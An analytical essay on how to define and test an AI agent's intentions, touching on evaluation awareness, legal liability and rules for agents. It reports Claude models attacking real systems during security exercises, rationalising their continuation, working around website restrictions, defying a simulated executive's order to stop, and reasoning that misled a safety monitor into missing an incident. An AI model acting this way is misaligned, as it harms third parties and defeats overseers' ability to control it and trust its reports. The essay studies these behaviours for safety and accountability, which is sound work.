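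Ward and colleagues change the further condition that an intended result must be the best one the agent thinks possible, because it gives the wrong answer when the best result depends on luck. Their example is an app that recommends shows and earns more the longer someone watches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one night in ten the viewer falls asleep and the app plays for 8 hours, whatever it recommended. On other nights the viewer watches an addictive show for 2 hours and turns off a dull one immediately.

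- Recommending the addictive show earns 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 hours on average.
- Recommending the dull show earns 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 hours.

The best possible result is 8 hours of viewing, which happens if the viewer falls asleep while watching. Under the 2018 definition, the app therefore intends the viewer to fall asleep, although it can't influence whether that happens, and doesn't intend the 2 hours of addictive viewing, although they are the whole reason for its choice.

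Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing an outcome only in some circumstances, which they call settings. An agent that follows a policy π intends an outcome in a setting if, for some alternative policy π′,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcome fixed as π would leave it in the chosen settings),

where EU is expected utility and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. If we guarantee the 2 hours on the nights when the viewer stays awake, the dull show also earns 2.6 hours, so the app intends those 2 hours. Guaranteeing the 8 hours on the other nights changes nothing, so the definition leaves them out. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision really does cause that outcome.

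A board that applied the definition only to what happened would miss failed attempts. If the assistant opens a celebrity's file to find gossip and the file is empty, it hasn't caused anyone to learn anything. The board should also ask what the assistant intended in the settings where the file does contain gossip.

### Testing an agent from the outside

The definition depends on the agent's beliefs and values, which are hard to determine from software. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that requires only observing behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome in the agent's environment and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, and if guaranteeing anything less would not have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome.

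They prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions:

1. The agent always chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, however the tester changes its environment.
2. If the original policy and the alternative are equally good, the agent chooses the alternative.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what the original policy would have produced anyway doesn't change how good that policy is. So if an agent that always chooses the best policy then abandons it, the alternative must have become at least as good, which is what the definition requires. The other direction needs the second assumption. Suppose Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway and watering took no effort, she might keep watering out of habit, and we would wrongly conclude from the test that she had never cared whether they grew.

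Real systems satisfy these assumptions only roughly. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, asks whether AI systems that fail are pursuing goals nobody intended or taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. A system that acts nonsensically could happen to change course when a tester intervenes, and the test result would then falsely indicate an intention.

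Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test is also very inclusive, because any system that adapts can qualify as having intentions. A thermostat stops heating a room that is guaranteed to be warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. A hospital board can therefore use a positive result to identify what its assistant steers towards, but not to decide whether the assistant deserves blame.

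Ward and colleagues applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent kept heading for the far end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. On ordinary levels, both agents run to the end and collect the coin, so we can't tell an agent's aim from its success there.

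Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. The test therefore identified intended means as well as ends, though these were single conversations and don't show how reliable the test is.

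### When the test changes the agent

The test went wrong in a fourth conversation. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that happened to contain instructions for making an explosive, and it did. Ward and colleagues then had the user add that he already knew how to make the explosive, so that he would have this knowledge whether or not GPT-4 translated the text. GPT-4 now refused. Under the test, this change implied that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

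Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the new sentence named the explosive. It would then resemble a man who, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian without knowing it is his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In this second case, they allow that GPT-4 may have taught the user intentionally.

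The problem is general, because a tester can usually guarantee an outcome for a language model only by telling it something, and a sentence can also change what the model understands or what it is trying to do. One remedy is a control prompt that mentions the outcome without guaranteeing it. Suppose a hospital suspects that its assistant opens celebrities' files for gossip, and runs the same task 100 times with each of three prompts:

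| Prompt | Times it opens the file |
|---|---|
| The ordinary task | 80 |
| The task, with a remark that the file contains gossip | 75 |
| The task, with the gossip itself supplied | 30 |

With these invented numbers, mentioning gossip lowers the figure by only 5, and supplying it lowers the figure by a further 45, which is good evidence that the assistant wanted the gossip. If the remark alone had lowered the figure to 30, the test would have shown only that the assistant behaves better when someone brings up gossip. Mentioning an apple served a similar purpose in the banana conversation.

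A control prompt can't help if the model recognises a test and so behaves differently in all three conditions. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how often this happens with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judging model scored each transcript of its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the score meant that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, we can't tell whether a good result in a test of intention would carry over to a hospital.

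### Testing an excuse

The most informative recent test of this kind is an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. The assessment examined this excuse. If it is true, the attacks would resemble a nurse opening the wrong record by accident.

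To check, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. If a false belief explained an attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that this was not a simulation, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to say that the system was real.

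Claude Opus 4.7 had a different excuse, because it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its mistake about authorisation seems to have affected what it did. Anthropic still calls its conduct reckless because the model almost never questioned the assumption.

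Anthropic now thinks its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Neither is an intention to do harm. The company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, so a test for bad aims alone would have cleared all the models.

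These tests also have limits. Anthropic later put newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. The models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped if the environment had been real.

The incidents also show that an agent's account of itself can mislead a judge that relies on it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems reads models' written reasoning. When the company ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, and the monitor missed the incident.

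### How people blame machines

People seem to give a machine's intentions less weight than a person's. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues told volunteers about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot switched it to another track, where it would kill one. The volunteers expected the robot, more than the repairman, to switch the train, and they blamed it more if it did not. In 2021, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz reported similar judgements of blame for robots in the United States and Japan.

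Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to a much wider range of stories in their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*. Some participants read about a person's action, and others read about a machine doing the same thing. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. This pattern fits the coal mine case, where a robot that does nothing allows the worse outcome.

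It is less clear why people do this. They may think that machines can't have intentions, or they may have had no idea what the machine in the story was aiming at, though they could easily imagine a person's aims. These explanations lead to different predictions about a machine that writes out its reasons. All of this work also predates the chatbots that many people now talk to every day, so the pattern may have changed. A useful replication would state the machine's aim as explicitly as the person's and show that this aim affected what the machine did.

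For now, a hospital shouldn't expect a program trained on judgments of nurses to predict how patients will judge a software assistant. If Hidalgo and colleagues are right, patients would judge the assistant more harshly than a nurse for leaking a file by accident, but less harshly for looking for gossip and finding none.

### Should the law ignore an AI's intentions?

Many laws require proof of what a defendant had in mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do. As a result, they say, there might be no liability under such laws when people use AI agents to do things that would be unlawful if done with intent.

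Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, which the law already uses in many areas. A court can require reasonable care, as in negligence, or impose strict liability. It can also ascribe an intention, by presuming that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of an act. Ayres and Balkin hold the people who design, deploy and use the program responsible for the risks it creates, rather than the program itself. If a hospital's AI assistant leaked a patient's file, the patient could show, for example, that a careful hospital would have limited which files the assistant could open, without having to prove what the assistant intended.

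Negligence depends on what a defendant could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* explains that a developer may claim nobody could have foreseen a harm because the agent caused it in a new or obscure way. The article argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place, which seems right, at least for familiar kinds of harm. A hospital can predict that an assistant with access to every file might leak one, even if it can't predict how.

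It can also be hard to find someone to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that the law has recognised nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders who could be questioned and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. Rajagopalan sees this as a problem of enforcement that legal personhood wouldn't solve. Objective standards don't solve it either, because they define carelessness without identifying who was responsible for taking care.

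Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree more directly. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine. Treating the conduct this way wouldn't make the AI a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate an AI's legal status from how the law attributes intent and responsibility, and the conduct may be attributable to developers, deployers or users.

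Both proposals keep responsibility with people and let courts ascribe intentions, but they differ on whether evidence about what the AI was pursuing should matter. The behavioural test could supply such evidence. If a company's chatbot kept pressing customers to reveal private information and stopped only when it already had it, a court could reasonably treat the pressure as deliberate, even if no employee had planned it. However, the court would also need to see the control prompts, and a company that could run thousands of tests might show only the favourable ones.

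In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. An agent would then apply the rule test to its own choices before anyone is harmed. But this still requires a theory of intention, because an agent can't follow some laws, such as those against fraud, without checking its own aims.

### Rules for agents with hidden aims

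AI companies already face these questions with their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude, while working on a task, took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. In several kinds of cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

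Suppose a model gets round a restriction only because it needs some data to finish a task someone gave it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends to get past the restriction, because it wouldn't have done so if it were going to get the data anyway. But this is only a means to finishing the task, which is a harmless end. A judge who looked only at the end would clear the model, while one who checked whether it had respected the restriction would not.

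Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, judges a model's actions by rule. It tells models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and puts human control above finishing the task, so a good purpose doesn't excuse a violation. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the draft should guide the development of models from 2027.

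There is a good argument for holding agents to rules when their aims are uncertain. Suppose that allowing a well-meant and well-judged violation does good worth 1, and allowing an ill-meant or badly mistaken one does harm worth 9. Allowing the violations that pass an intention test then makes sense only if more than 90% of them are well meant and well judged. If half of all attempted violations meet that description, the test has to be right more than 90% of the time. No published test of a language model's aims comes with evidence of such accuracy, and models that can persuade a monitor with their own reasoning will make it harder to achieve. Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals.

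The argument is weaker when violations do little harm or when stopping does a lot of harm. In case B, an assistant that leaves the record closed and calls a doctor has done well if the doctor answers in ten seconds, but not if nobody answers. A hospital can write an emergency exception for such cases that depends on the patient's condition, which staff can check, rather than on what the assistant was trying to do.

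Some good acts are harder to write rules for in advance. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario that Anthropic researchers constructed, in which the company was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, a simulated chief executive told it to stop, and it carried on. If the danger was real, a model that always obeyed such an order would have kept quiet about it. But the people in charge can't tell from this behaviour whether a model is right about the danger, wrong about it, or using it as a pretext. One compromise is a rule that a model may always report a concern through an approved channel but may never act on it alone.

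Judging by rules alone also misses case C, so an assistant could collect gossip for months. With a nurse, the hospital would have to wait for a violation, but it can test the assistant beforehand by copying it, running it on invented patients, and supplying the gossip in only some runs. These tests are too unreliable to excuse a violation, but they can give a hospital reason not to install an assistant, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to further investigation.

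A developer who ignored aims and beliefs would also have trouble fixing a model that broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 both broke into systems they had no permission to enter, and a log of violations would have listed them together. Clearer instructions about which systems were part of the exercise would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, because clues about authorisation changed what it did. They would probably have helped much less with Mythos 5, which mostly carried on when the evidence against its excuse grew stronger.
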